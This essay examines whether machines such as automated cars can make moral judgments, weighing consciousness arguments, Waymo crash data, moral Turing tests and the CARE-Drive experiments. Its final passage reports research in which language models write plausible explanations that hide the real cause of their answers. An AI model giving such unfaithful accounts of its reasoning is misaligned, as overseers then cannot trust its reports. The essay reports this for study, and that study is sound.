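Semler rejects Véliz's main claim. She argues that four capacities needed for moral agency can each exist without phenomenal consciousness: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Her argument about action relies on functional accounts of belief and desire, and on everyday cases in which people act without attending to what they are doing. Experienced drivers, for instance, often don't notice each press of the brake.

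Pain is a moral concept that seems hard to grasp without consciousness, because how it feels seems to be what matters about it. Semler replies that people have two ways of thinking about pain. One comes from feeling it, and the other, which they use when somebody else is hurt, includes knowing that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people behave. On this view, a being that knew all this but had never been in pain could still work out what it owed people.

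She gives Rodogno a similar answer. The blind woman surely has the concept of red, even if she lacks part of it, since nobody has every part of any concept. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and might guess that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood. Her concept can be useful even if, as one could object, she depends on sighted people for all this, just as an unfeeling robot would have to borrow its idea of cruelty from people who have suffered it. Most people get their concept of radiation from physicists, and they know to stay away from it.

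Semler also denies that a moral agent must feel moved by a reason. A person can find out that someone is in pain by seeing it, by being told or by knowing its physical signs, and it doesn't matter which. She can also decide without emotion. If we learned that feelings had played no part in someone's long series of flexible, sensible moral decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she had ignored the reasons. Feelings can also lead people to decide badly. Semler cites Ronald Arkin's argument that unmanned weapons might behave better than soldiers because they don't feel fear or frustration.

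The hardest objection for Semler is that understanding takes at least a little experience. Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because that person knows what some kind of pain is like. Semler responds with cases where people's own experience seems to contribute little to their understanding. In one, Mel has been sad, but that doesn't mean she understands depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it does. In another, people understand that hurting an octopus is wrong, though they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

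The octopus example supports Semler less than it seems to. People worry about octopuses because they think octopuses suffer, and they may know what suffering is only because they have suffered. Semler acknowledges that the people in her examples are all conscious, and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. But she argues that her opponents must still explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having felt pain helps someone understand wrongs in general. For instance, it isn't obvious how remembering a stubbed toe helps a driver understand why she shouldn't take someone else's turn at a junction.

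### Psychopaths

Psychopaths seem to be real-life evidence on this question, because many are intelligent and can discuss moral arguments but feel little guilt or sympathy. Véliz uses them to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency. She follows the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that psychopaths aren't full moral agents because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons.

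But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so they can't show directly what happens without sentience. Véliz answers that moral agency requires sentience, because moral emotions such as guilt depend on it, but that sentience alone isn't enough. She also cites evidence that more callous people tend to tolerate more pain, which suggests that dulled feeling may contribute to their indifference.

Elisa Aaltola makes the argument more precise by distinguishing cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else is feeling, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. According to the research she draws on, psychopaths are strong in cognitive empathy and weak in affective empathy, while autistic people show the opposite pattern. She concludes that moral agency needs affective empathy, which would mean that a being without experiences could not be a moral agent.

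Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be bad moral agents, who understand morality perfectly well but don't act on it. Or they may fall short of moral agency because of their many other problems with governing their own conduct. A fair test would need someone with excellent cognitive empathy, good self-control and no affective empathy, and Semler points out that no such being exists.

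The imaginary soldier who obeys every rule of war and is unmoved by suffering is closer to Semler's robot, because he has perfect self-control. But he doesn't care what happens to anyone, whereas the robot is supposed to care, in the sense of wanting people to be well off, without feeling anything.

### Can anything care without feeling?

Véliz would say that nothing could motivate a robot that lacks consciousness. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the idea that people always act for their own pleasure. Some people help a stranger because it is right, or for the stranger's sake, and Kantians think reason alone can motivate us to do our duty. A being without consciousness could also want others to do well. Semler suggests that it might even have more desires about others than about itself, since satisfying selfish desires would bring it no pleasure.

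This reply shows that people needn't act *in order to* feel good, but not that they could act without feeling anything. A driver who drops back purely for the cyclist's sake may still be moved by sympathy, so Hume's followers can accept what Semler says about selfishness without giving up their own view.

A related weakness is that her examples of unfelt beliefs and desires all involve conscious people. John Searle held that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. If he was right, Kaitlyn's unnoticed belief that Switzerland is a country is a real belief, but a robot's stored sentence about Switzerland isn't. Functionalists reject Searle's condition, but Kaitlyn's case can't show that they are right.

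Véliz's argument has a gap in the same place. She writes that "entities that do not feel cannot value", which Semler denies. The foot example persuades only readers who already think that moving because someone is in pain requires knowing how pain feels. A doctor born unable to feel pain could presumably still give a patient an anaesthetic for the patient's sake. Véliz can answer that the doctor has felt other kinds of distress, so this example doesn't refute her. But it makes the zombie's ignorance of pain seem less important than its lack of any feeling.

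So neither side has proved its case about beings that feel nothing. Semler acknowledges that she hasn't proved hers, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary. She also accepts that her argument won't convince people who put emotions at the centre of moral responsibility.

Semler does not think today's AI systems qualify as moral agents. Her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), argues that under either of two leading theories of mental states, existing language models and reinforcement learning systems have none, and so can't act intentionally. It also finds only a minimal level of moral competence in AI systems. Semler argues that handing moral decisions to such systems is wrong even if their outputs are accurate, because it replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. She adds that even a genuine artificial moral agent would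 be unsuited to some roles in the moral community if it lacked consciousness.

### Changing the criteria

Semler asks whether an unfeeling machine could fit the usual, demanding concept of a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004) changed the concept instead. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they wanted a "mind-less morality" that would let people discuss what artificial systems do without first deciding whether those systems have feelings, free will or mental states.

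Floridi and Sanders require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive agent changes state in response to a stimulus, an autonomous one can also change state without a stimulus, and an adaptable one can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to look at.

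An automated car is interactive, because it brakes when a cyclist brakes. It is autonomous if it can also change state without an outside prompt. But if its network stays fixed between software updates, the car on its own isn't adaptable. Someone considering the fleet and the training that changes its software together could describe the same cars as parts of an adaptable system.

Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on what the observer measures. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold is a gap of 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist. A car that always leaves 1.6 metres is good and would become evil if it left 1.4 metres even once in a million passes. The result is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on why the car left the gap. Floridi and Sanders accept that their approach greatly enlarges the class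 of moral agents, which would also include some animals and organisations.

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, defended the traditional account against this kind of expansion. She found that computer systems meet four of its five conditions for moral agency but fail a crucial one because they have no mental states. Even if we described some of their states as mental, these wouldn't include intentions to act that come from an agent's freedom. But she held that computer systems have intentionality, so they belong within morality in a way that natural objects such as rocks don't. A later printing, *Computer Systems* (2011), describes them as "moral entities but not, alone, moral agents". The word "alone" allows for the possibility that a computer is part of what a person does as a moral agent.

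Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, criticized Floridi and Sanders directly. Another reply, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, used Floridi and Sanders' own method to argue against them. It considers a hypothetical table that controls what an artificial agent does. A user may see only that the agent acts by itself, but the designer can see whether the agent can modify its table. The paper argues that an agent that can't modify its table isn't a moral agent, and that the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

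Part of this dispute is about how to use the term "moral agent". A car could qualify under Floridi and Sanders's definition without having judged anything. That definition suits their purpose but doesn't settle whether machines can make moral judgments. Johnson's objection is relevant to that question, but it depends on freedom as much as on consciousness, and a functionalist would reject the claim that machines can never have mental states.

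### A driver who feels nothing

In a thought experiment, two cars wait behind the same cyclist on different days. A conscientious woman drives one, and a system that feels nothing drives the other. In every possible situation, the system makes the decision she would make, because of the same considerations. Both drivers drop back if the cyclist wobbles, and if the cyclist waves them past, both check the road ahead before going.

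The second car doesn't feel the woman's tension when the bicycle wobbles or her relief after passing it safely. Neither feeling affects the cyclist's safety, since both cars pass at the same distance and speed. If the cyclist had to choose between the unfeeling system and a kind-hearted driver who was often distracted, it would be sensible to choose the system.

An automated vehicle's lack of feelings might matter to a cyclist it has injured. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers compensation. Many victims would want more than that. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson pointed out that having your hand trodden on by accident may hurt as much as having it trodden on in contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. People care about the attitudes behind what others do to them. The vehicle's system could apologize to the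 cyclist, but it couldn't be sorry as a human driver could.

Feeling also gives people a reason to trust a driver in untested situations. Someone who is shaken by a near miss will probably take more care the next day, even on an unfamiliar road. The example avoids this problem by stipulating that the system matches the woman in every situation, which nobody could check. Véliz doubts that engineers will build a full equivalent of a human moral agent. That doubt is reasonable for real cars, but it is about whether an unfeeling system would decide well. If one did, and the cyclist's fear affected its decisions in all the ways it affects the woman's, it is hard to say what feeling would add to the judgment itself. The case for requiring consciousness is stronger for remorse and blame than for moral judgment.

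There is no accepted evidence that any driving system is conscious. A car can detect that a tyre is losing air, but nobody has found a reason to think that it feels pain when this happens. Véliz admits that she can't prove algorithms feel nothing, but says she can't prove it of rocks either. She suspects that sentience may require a living body, with a heart that races and skin that sweats.

If consciousness is necessary, today's cars make no moral judgments, and better driving alone, such as hitting fewer cyclists, won't change that. If Semler is right, the cars' lack of feeling doesn't settle whether they make moral judgments, and answering that question requires finding out what their decisions respond to.

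## What would count as evidence of moral judgment in a machine?

Someone watching a car pass a cyclist can't see whether the cyclist's nervousness affected how the car drove. An investigator has to infer this from the car's record, its answers to moral questions, its behaviour in tests or the workings of its software. A finding from any of these sources is good evidence of moral judgment only if it would be much less likely in a machine that made no moral judgments.

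Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a car makes moral judgments, and the car then drives for a year without hitting a cyclist. If 95% of cars that make moral judgments would manage this, and so would 90% of well-engineered cars that don't, the ratio is about 1.06 and the chance rises only to 10.5%. Suppose instead that the car passes a test that 80% of cars that make moral judgments would pass, but only 10% of other cars would. The ratio is then 8, and the chance rises to 47%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a well-chosen test could clearly provide stronger evidence than years of good driving.

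### Safety records

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 58 for the human drivers and 3 for Waymo. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the company also reports 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists.

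A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, broadly supports these claims. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the study compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer of the kinds of crashes people typically report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin they were in 4% more crashes, though the sample was small. Some critics cited by Infobae object to comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with a national fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works.

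A good average can also hide a particular failing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Waymo had already recalled its software because its cars drove past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the violations it covered did not worsen the crash figures.

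Even a perfect crash record would not show how moral considerations entered the car's decisions. Waymo's cars never drive drunk or look at a phone, and they can monitor every direction at once, which may be enough to explain the figures. Crash statistics also omit much of what matters to the cyclist. A car could frighten her by following her closely for ten minutes, and its crash record would be unaffected. Poor brakes could also give a machine with excellent judgment a bad record.

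Some philosophers would give results more weight than this. In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) argues that decisions and actions matter at least as much as the processing behind them. In her view, a machine can be a moral agent if it consistently behaves morally and learns from its behaviour to do better. But she also requires a moral action to aim at the good and not just happen to achieve it, and a crash record can't show whether a vehicle's actions had that aim.

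### A collision outside a school

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, she had got out of a car in a queue and hurried from behind a large SUV into the Waymo's path. The Waymo was going 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

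Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the human driver's collision would have had more than five times the energy, because energy rises with the square of speed.

But this comparison concerns what happened after the child came into view. A considerate driver might already have slowed down, since it was drop-off time and other children were around. NHTSA (2026) notes that a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were also nearby. It is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution". The NTSB adds that a 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet before where the car hit her.

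By a rough calculation, a car that braked equally hard over the same distance could have stopped completely from just under 16 mph. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Here that difference is 17² − 6², or 253, whose square root is about 15.9. At 15 mph the car would have stopped short of the girl, although it would also have arrived later, when she was somewhere else. How fast to drive past a school is a moral question as well as a technical one, and Waymo's comparison doesn't address it.

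Waymo (2026) has since introduced a more ambitious model of a careful human driver, the Reference Driver or ReD, developed with Delft University of Technology. The car magazine MotorBox reports that the January comparison used an earlier model, and that such models simulated only last-second reactions. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) explain the research behind ReD in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Their simulated driver continually predicts what another vehicle will do, initially assuming that the vehicle will obey the rules of the road. If events turn out badly for the driver's current plan, a quantity called surprise builds up, and above a threshold the driver looks for a new plan. It prefers plans that maintain its desired speed, keep it in its lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, leave a safety margin, and prevent collisions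 or at least reduce their speed.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand until it behaved like human drivers in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car cutting across. They then tested it with the same settings in a third, where a car failed to give way at a junction. They report that it closely reproduced human behaviour, but all three tests involved other vehicles, not pedestrians.

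According to Waymo, ReD can also represent how a competent driver anticipates and avoids danger. That would make it a fairer standard for a case like Santa Monica. But one of the simulated driver's preferences is to keep to its desired speed, and somebody has to decide what speed a careful person would want to drive outside a school. A car that outperforms ReD is very good at avoiding collisions, but it may have slowed down because children were nearby or only because its map listed a lower speed for that street.

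### Passing for human

Testers can also ask a machine for moral verdicts and compare them with people's. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a moral version of the Turing test. A judge questions a person and a machine about morality without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if the judge can't identify it more often than chance. This test favours machines that talk well, so they also considered giving the judge descriptions of the person's and the machine's actions.

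A machine could fail that test by behaving too well, since a car that never crowded a cyclist would stand out among human drivers. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge decides whether the machine or the person is less moral, and the machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it more often than the person. They worried that even this might set the standard too low. DeBaets explains that people often act immorally, and that we may not accept from machines what we tolerate from one another.

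In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz rejected tests based on imitation, arguing that they are vulnerable to deception and poor reasoning. A car that picked up bad habits from impatient drivers would be harder to tell from a person, so it would score better on such a test. They wanted verification instead, in which engineers design a reasoning process that others can inspect and that reliably predicts what the system will do.

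Language models later made the test practical to run. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, a model from 2023, without telling them who or what had written each one. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy they seemed, so GPT-4 passed the comparative version of the test. But when asked which evaluations came from a computer, participants guessed correctly more often than chance. GPT-4 failed this part, possibly because its answers seemed too good, much as Allen, Varner and Zinser had feared.

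Admirable moral prose is weak evidence that a model makes moral judgments. A network trained on a vast amount of human moral writing would probably produce such prose whether or not it made moral judgments, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Most researchers measure how far a model's answers agree with people's. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate AI moral reasoning, objects that existing benchmarks mainly check whether models reproduce the spread of human values, and rarely check whether a model can identify a moral principle and apply it correctly. Agreement is an especially poor measure in the cyclist's case. Most of the experts in the *CARE-Drive* research favoured overtaking, so a model that always overtook would match the majority even if it hadn't detected the cyclist.

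### From performance to competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a different aim in the journal *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of May's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. May said it is possible to perform well without understanding.

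Competence in this sense is close to moral judgment but not identical. A machine that treated a cyclist's fear as a reason but consistently gave it far too little weight would be making moral judgments badly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also considers a stronger sense of competence, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models lack it. Haas and colleagues' version is more useful here because it can be tested, at least partly.

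Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing for moral competence. One is the facsimile problem, in which a model reproduces moral reasoning from its training data without reasoning about the case at hand. That data already includes the standard dilemmas and decades of commentary on them. They therefore want adversarial tests, with new questions designed to catch a model that is only imitating. UAB Reporter mentions one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. A model that only matched patterns might treat this as incest without checking whether the usual objections to incest apply.

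Another obstacle is that many considerations can matter in the same case, and their importance depends on the context. Deceiving your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you do it on a Monday or a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues propose varying both relevant and irrelevant details within the same question. This can also provide positive evidence that a model changes its answer when relevant details change and keeps it when only irrelevant ones do. Testers should vary the format too, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice.

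The last obstacle is moral pluralism. Moral views differ between cultures and areas of life, so one set of correct answers may not suit everyone. Haas and colleagues suggest that researchers may need a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Pluralism also makes a model's answers harder to interpret. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. If a model tells one passenger that obeying the law comes first and another that the cyclist's safety does, it may be respecting their different values, or it may have no view of its own.

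Researchers had rarely tested for competence when Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Their searches ended in July 2025, so they missed the newest work, but the pattern was very clear:

| What the papers did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Asked for verdicts | 68 |
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
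| Asked for justifications | 33 |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Tested whether the model weighs morally relevant features | 23 |
| Used a moral Turing test | 7 |
| Tested whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 |
| Tested whether justifications really grounded the verdicts | 0 |

The zero in the last row is the result that most weakens the case for treating such tests as evidence of moral judgment, because nobody can tell whether a model's reasons produced its verdict without checking.

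Snoswell and his co-authors also complain that nearly every paper gives the model a summary of the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. For example, a prompt might include the sentence "A nervous cyclist is ahead of you", but a driver would have to notice that the cyclist is nervous. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, try to correct this by testing whether models can pick out the relevant facts from irrelevant detail.

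### A test for the cyclist case

A test of an automated vehicle could combine these ideas by placing the car in a simulator behind the slow cyclist, at the double solid line, with the other lane empty. Overtaking and waiting are both defensible, so the tester marks neither choice wrong and looks for a pattern in what the car does. The tester writes down beforehand which patterns would count for and against judgment, so that nobody can explain away an awkward result.

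To begin with, the tester changes one thing at a time and runs each scene 100 times, because the car may not always do the same thing. These results are invented:

| Scene | Times the car overtakes |
|---|---|
| Calm cyclist in a red jacket | 30 |
| The same cyclist, tense and glancing back at the car | 70 |
| Calm cyclist in a yellow jacket | 33 |
| Calm cyclist who keeps turning to look at a field | 36 |

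Chance alone would typically produce differences of 6 or 7 between rows, so only the cyclist's nervousness has a clear effect. The last row is the most important check, because if the car had overtaken 68 times when the cyclist was admiring a field, it would be responding to head movements rather than unease. Even the jacket's colour could be relevant at dusk if it made her harder to see.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of irrelevant change to avoid a problem with letting one language model mark another's moral answers. Researchers would first have to know that the marker is morally sensitive. It is easier to check whether the model being tested still picks out the same moral features after a change that shouldn't matter.

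Nervous cyclists also tend to wobble, so the car may be responding only to the risk of a collision. That risk is a moral reason too, but a different one from the cyclist's discomfort. The tester can separate the two by using one cyclist who looks frightened but rides straight, and another who looks relaxed but weaves. Varying how often the cyclist looks back would also help to check that the car's responses follow an understandable pattern.

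The tester should record how much room the car leaves the cyclist, as well as whether it overtakes. If a separate safety layer prevents the car from crossing the line, the car can respond to the cyclist's fear only by dropping back.

Next, the tester tries an unfamiliar case in which the slow vehicle is a cargo bicycle carrying a coffin, with mourners cycling behind it in a long line. The car could safely overtake some of the mourners and pull back in halfway along the line, but cutting into a funeral procession is disrespectful. In the matching scene, the bicycle carries a sofa and the people behind are friends helping with a move. A car that treats the two scenes alike may lack any grasp of respect, or it may have failed to recognise the coffin, so the tester needs to check what the car detected before concluding that its moral judgment is at fault.

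If the model writes out its reasoning before it drives, the tester can check whether that reasoning affects the driving. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested language models this way in 2023. They cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. For the car, the tester could keep the images the same and change "she looks nervous" to "she looks relaxed" in the model's text. If the car drives exactly as before, the sentence wasn't the reason it drove that way.

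A change in the driving would not be conclusive either. The tester should also try a version of the text that says the car should overtake because the cyclist's jacket is yellow. If the car follows this as readily as it follows the sentence about her nerves, it is obeying the text regardless of how good the reason is.

End-to-end models produce no text to edit, so the tester has to intervene inside the network. At each stage the network turns a scene into a long list of numbers, its internal state. The tester records these states for many nervous cyclists and many calm ones, then calculates the average difference and adds it to the state while the car is following a calm cyclist:

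new state = original state + k × (average for nervous cyclists − average for calm cyclists)

The number k controls the strength of the change. If the car now treats the calm cyclist as nervous, that pattern of numbers affects its decisions. Adding a random pattern of the same size should not have the same effect. Subtracting the pattern while the car follows a nervous cyclist should make it treat her as calm.

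This experiment could also show how far the pattern resembles a belief. If the pattern changes only the timing of one manoeuvre, it is closer to the unease score in the invented planner. A functionalist would have some reason to call it a belief that someone is uneasy if it also affects how much room the car leaves and where the car predicts the cyclist will go, and if it also appears when the car encounters a nervous pedestrian.

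Failing any one part of the tests would count against moral judgment, but some failures would count more than others. The most serious would be detecting the cyclist's fear and driving the same way regardless. Driving differently because of a jacket would be less serious, because irrelevant things affect people's moral judgments too. Testing human drivers on the same scenes would show how much inconsistency is normal, without assuming that their behaviour is ideal. The tests would also allow for reasonable mistakes, which Snoswell and colleagues accept in any reasonable agent.

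Passing every part would be harder to interpret. MINT Lab, Kilov and Lazar's research group at the Australian National University, observes that it is easier to show incompetence than to prove competence. One clear failure can disprove a general claim, but even after a hundred successes a system could still fail in the next scene.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives an extreme example of this difficulty, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It could pass any conversation test within that length just by looking up each reply. A similar car could store a sensible manoeuvre for every possible road scene. Nobody could build one, since a scene with only 40 yes-or-no facts has over a trillion versions. But two machines can behave alike and reach their decisions very differently, so the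 interventions inside the network provide better evidence than any number of extra test scenes.

We can't see other people's reasons either, but we can reasonably infer them because other people have brains like ours and grew up in much the same way. When a stranger drops back from a frightened cyclist, we usually assume the stranger has noticed the cyclist's fear, because we would have. The inference is much weaker for a network that engineers trained to reproduce human behaviour, because the training rewards resemblance to people.

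Even interventions inside the network would not resolve the case of the sociopathic soldier, who responds to suffering only as the rules require. A tester could check whether a car is like the soldier by removing whatever in its network represents the traffic rules and seeing whether a cyclist's fear still affects its driving. If it did, someone could still object that the car had learned a rule about fear. That disagreement would be about what it means to treat something as a reason, and another experiment is unlikely to settle it.

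Behaviour also can't show whether the car feels anything, so Véliz could accept every result in the cyclist test and still deny that the car had made a moral judgment. Semler could reasonably respond to the same results by asking what more the car would have to do.

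## What have tests of driving models and language models found?

The closest real experiment to the cyclist test is *CARE-Drive*, which Suryana and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave an AI model a still picture of the slow cyclist, seen from the driver's seat, and a written description of the scene. They asked whether the car should overtake or stay behind, and checked whether a list of human reasons changed the model's answer.

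The picture came from CARLA, a driving simulator. The description added facts such as the cyclist's speed (13 km/h), her distance from the car (10 metres) and how long the car had been following her (24 seconds). That is long enough to make a human driver impatient and the cyclist uneasy. The researchers tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and asked each question 30 times, because these models don't always give the same answer.

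Without the list, all three models stayed behind the cyclist every time, even when told to think step by step. The researchers then added the list, which contained the thirteen categories of reasons from their interviews with specialists. The table shows how many times out of 30 each model chose to overtake on a road with no other traffic.

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
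|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, and think step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, and compare the two options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The list clearly changed the models' decisions, except those of the smallest model when it had no extra instructions about how to think. In 360 further runs with the largest model, every answer acknowledged that crossing the double line was illegal, so the models hadn't simply overlooked the line.

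It's less clear what in the list made the difference. The list came with a policy that put avoiding physical harm first and required the model to weigh the other reasons, including legality, against one another. A model that had been treating the law as binding might have overtaken just because it now had permission to break it. The experiment also compared all thirteen reasons with none, so it can't show whether the cyclist's comfort had any influence. Removing only comfort from the list would have tested that.

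### Which facts moved the decision

Using only the largest model, the researchers then kept the reasons in the prompt and changed the facts. They added an oncoming car and varied the number of seconds before the two cars would collide. They also varied the time spent behind the cyclist, whether another vehicle was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, and whether the model could explain itself at any length or only in a few sentences. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 3,600 runs.

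To separate the effects, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of overtaking. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 12.4% chance means odds of about 0.142. Lengthening the gap from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds multiplied the odds by 20.4:

0.142 × 20.4 ≈ 2.9, and 2.9 ÷ (1 + 2.9) ≈ 74%

| Change from the starting case | Odds multiplied by | Chance of overtaking |
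|---|---|---|
| None (1.7-second gap, 12 seconds behind the cyclist, nobody waiting, no hurry, explanation of any length) | – | 12.4% |
| Gap of 8.5 seconds | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| Vehicle waiting behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist | 0.95 | 11.9% |
| Explanation of only a few sentences | 0.015 | 0.2% |

These percentages come from the fitted curve. In the actual runs, the model almost never overtook when the gap was 1.7 seconds.

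The response to the gap makes sense, since more room means less danger. It is more disappointing that the time spent behind the cyclist had no detectable effect, because that factor stood for her growing discomfort. But even the shortest wait was longer than the 10 seconds after which Suryana and colleagues expected a cyclist to be uncomfortable, so the model may have given her discomfort full weight at every wait tested. A wait of three seconds would have been a better comparison.

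The passenger's hurry more than halved the odds of overtaking, which surprised the researchers. Being late is arguably no excuse for breaking the law, but a model that gave lateness no weight would have been equally likely to overtake with or without the hurry.

A vehicle waiting behind made overtaking more likely in these runs. But in an earlier round with no oncoming traffic, it cut overtaking from 77% to 40% of runs with long explanations and from 97% to 3% with short ones. A vehicle behind could be a reason to overtake, because the people in it are being held up, or a reason not to, because it might be about to overtake too. It's hard to see why its presence should favour crossing the line only when a car is coming the other way. This doesn't look like the understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require in responses to reasons.

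The length of the explanation is a worse problem, because it has no moral significance and yet reduced the odds by a factor of more than 60. In the earlier round, when an oncoming car was 8.5 seconds away, GPT-4.1 chose to overtake in 28 of 30 runs if it could explain itself at length and in none if it had only a few sentences. With long explanations, it overtook more often in front of that car than on an empty road (23 of 30 runs).

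Suryana and colleagues count those 28 runs as agreement with the experts, and they chose the prompt for the rest of the study partly on that basis. But the experts had recommended overtaking when the other lane was empty. Human drivers typically accept much shorter gaps than 8.5 seconds, so the model's choice is less reckless than it sounds. Because the researchers tuned the prompt to produce overtaking, how often the model then overtook is weak evidence of its own judgment, and the effects of changing the facts are better evidence.

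### Words about a road

All 3,600 runs used the same picture. It showed the oncoming car, but only the text specified whether that car was 1.7 or 8.5 seconds away, and only the text mentioned a vehicle behind or a hurried passenger. A model that ignored the picture could have produced the same results. The experiment therefore tested how the model used considerations pointed out to it and did not test whether it would notice them itself.

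The model was also slow, taking nearly 20 seconds to decide about the oncoming car when it could explain itself at length and more than 5 seconds with a short explanation. When the researchers connected it to a simulated car, they used short explanations and had the car match the cyclist's speed while waiting for an answer. The car overtook when the other lane was empty and stayed behind when a vehicle was coming. This was sensible, but with short explanations the model had almost never overtaken in front of oncoming traffic, however long the gap, so the simulation isn't much evidence that it was weighing anything.

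*CARE-Drive* describes its framework in the abstract as a test of whether human reasons causally influence decisions, but says in the discussion that it makes no causal claims. That disclaimer may be too cautious, because the researchers controlled whether the list was in the prompt and can fairly say that adding it caused the change. They can't say how it did so, or whether the model represented anyone's comfort in the process. They also acknowledge that 30 runs per setting is few and that they studied only one kind of situation. GPT-4.1 was already old at the time, and they left out newer models, such as GPT-5.2, because of cost and limited access. Other researchers can run the same test on any model.

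### Do stated reasons cause decisions?

*CARE-Drive* mainly tests reasons that people put into a model. Some driving models also generate their own reasons, as NVIDIA's Alpamayo does before it plans a path. Suryana and colleagues object that labellers wrote the explanations in Alpamayo's training data after seeing what the driver did. A model trained on such explanations may learn which words usually go with which manoeuvre, while something else determines the manoeuvre.

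NVIDIA rewards the network for paths that match its explanation, which makes mismatches rarer. But the network may still, in effect, choose to pass the cyclist before generating any text, and the text and the path would then agree anyway. The text could still have some influence on the path, and the edits proposed for the cyclist test would show how much.

Research on language models gives some reason to doubt that their explanations show how they reached their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning that models had written and found that more capable models tended to rely less on it.

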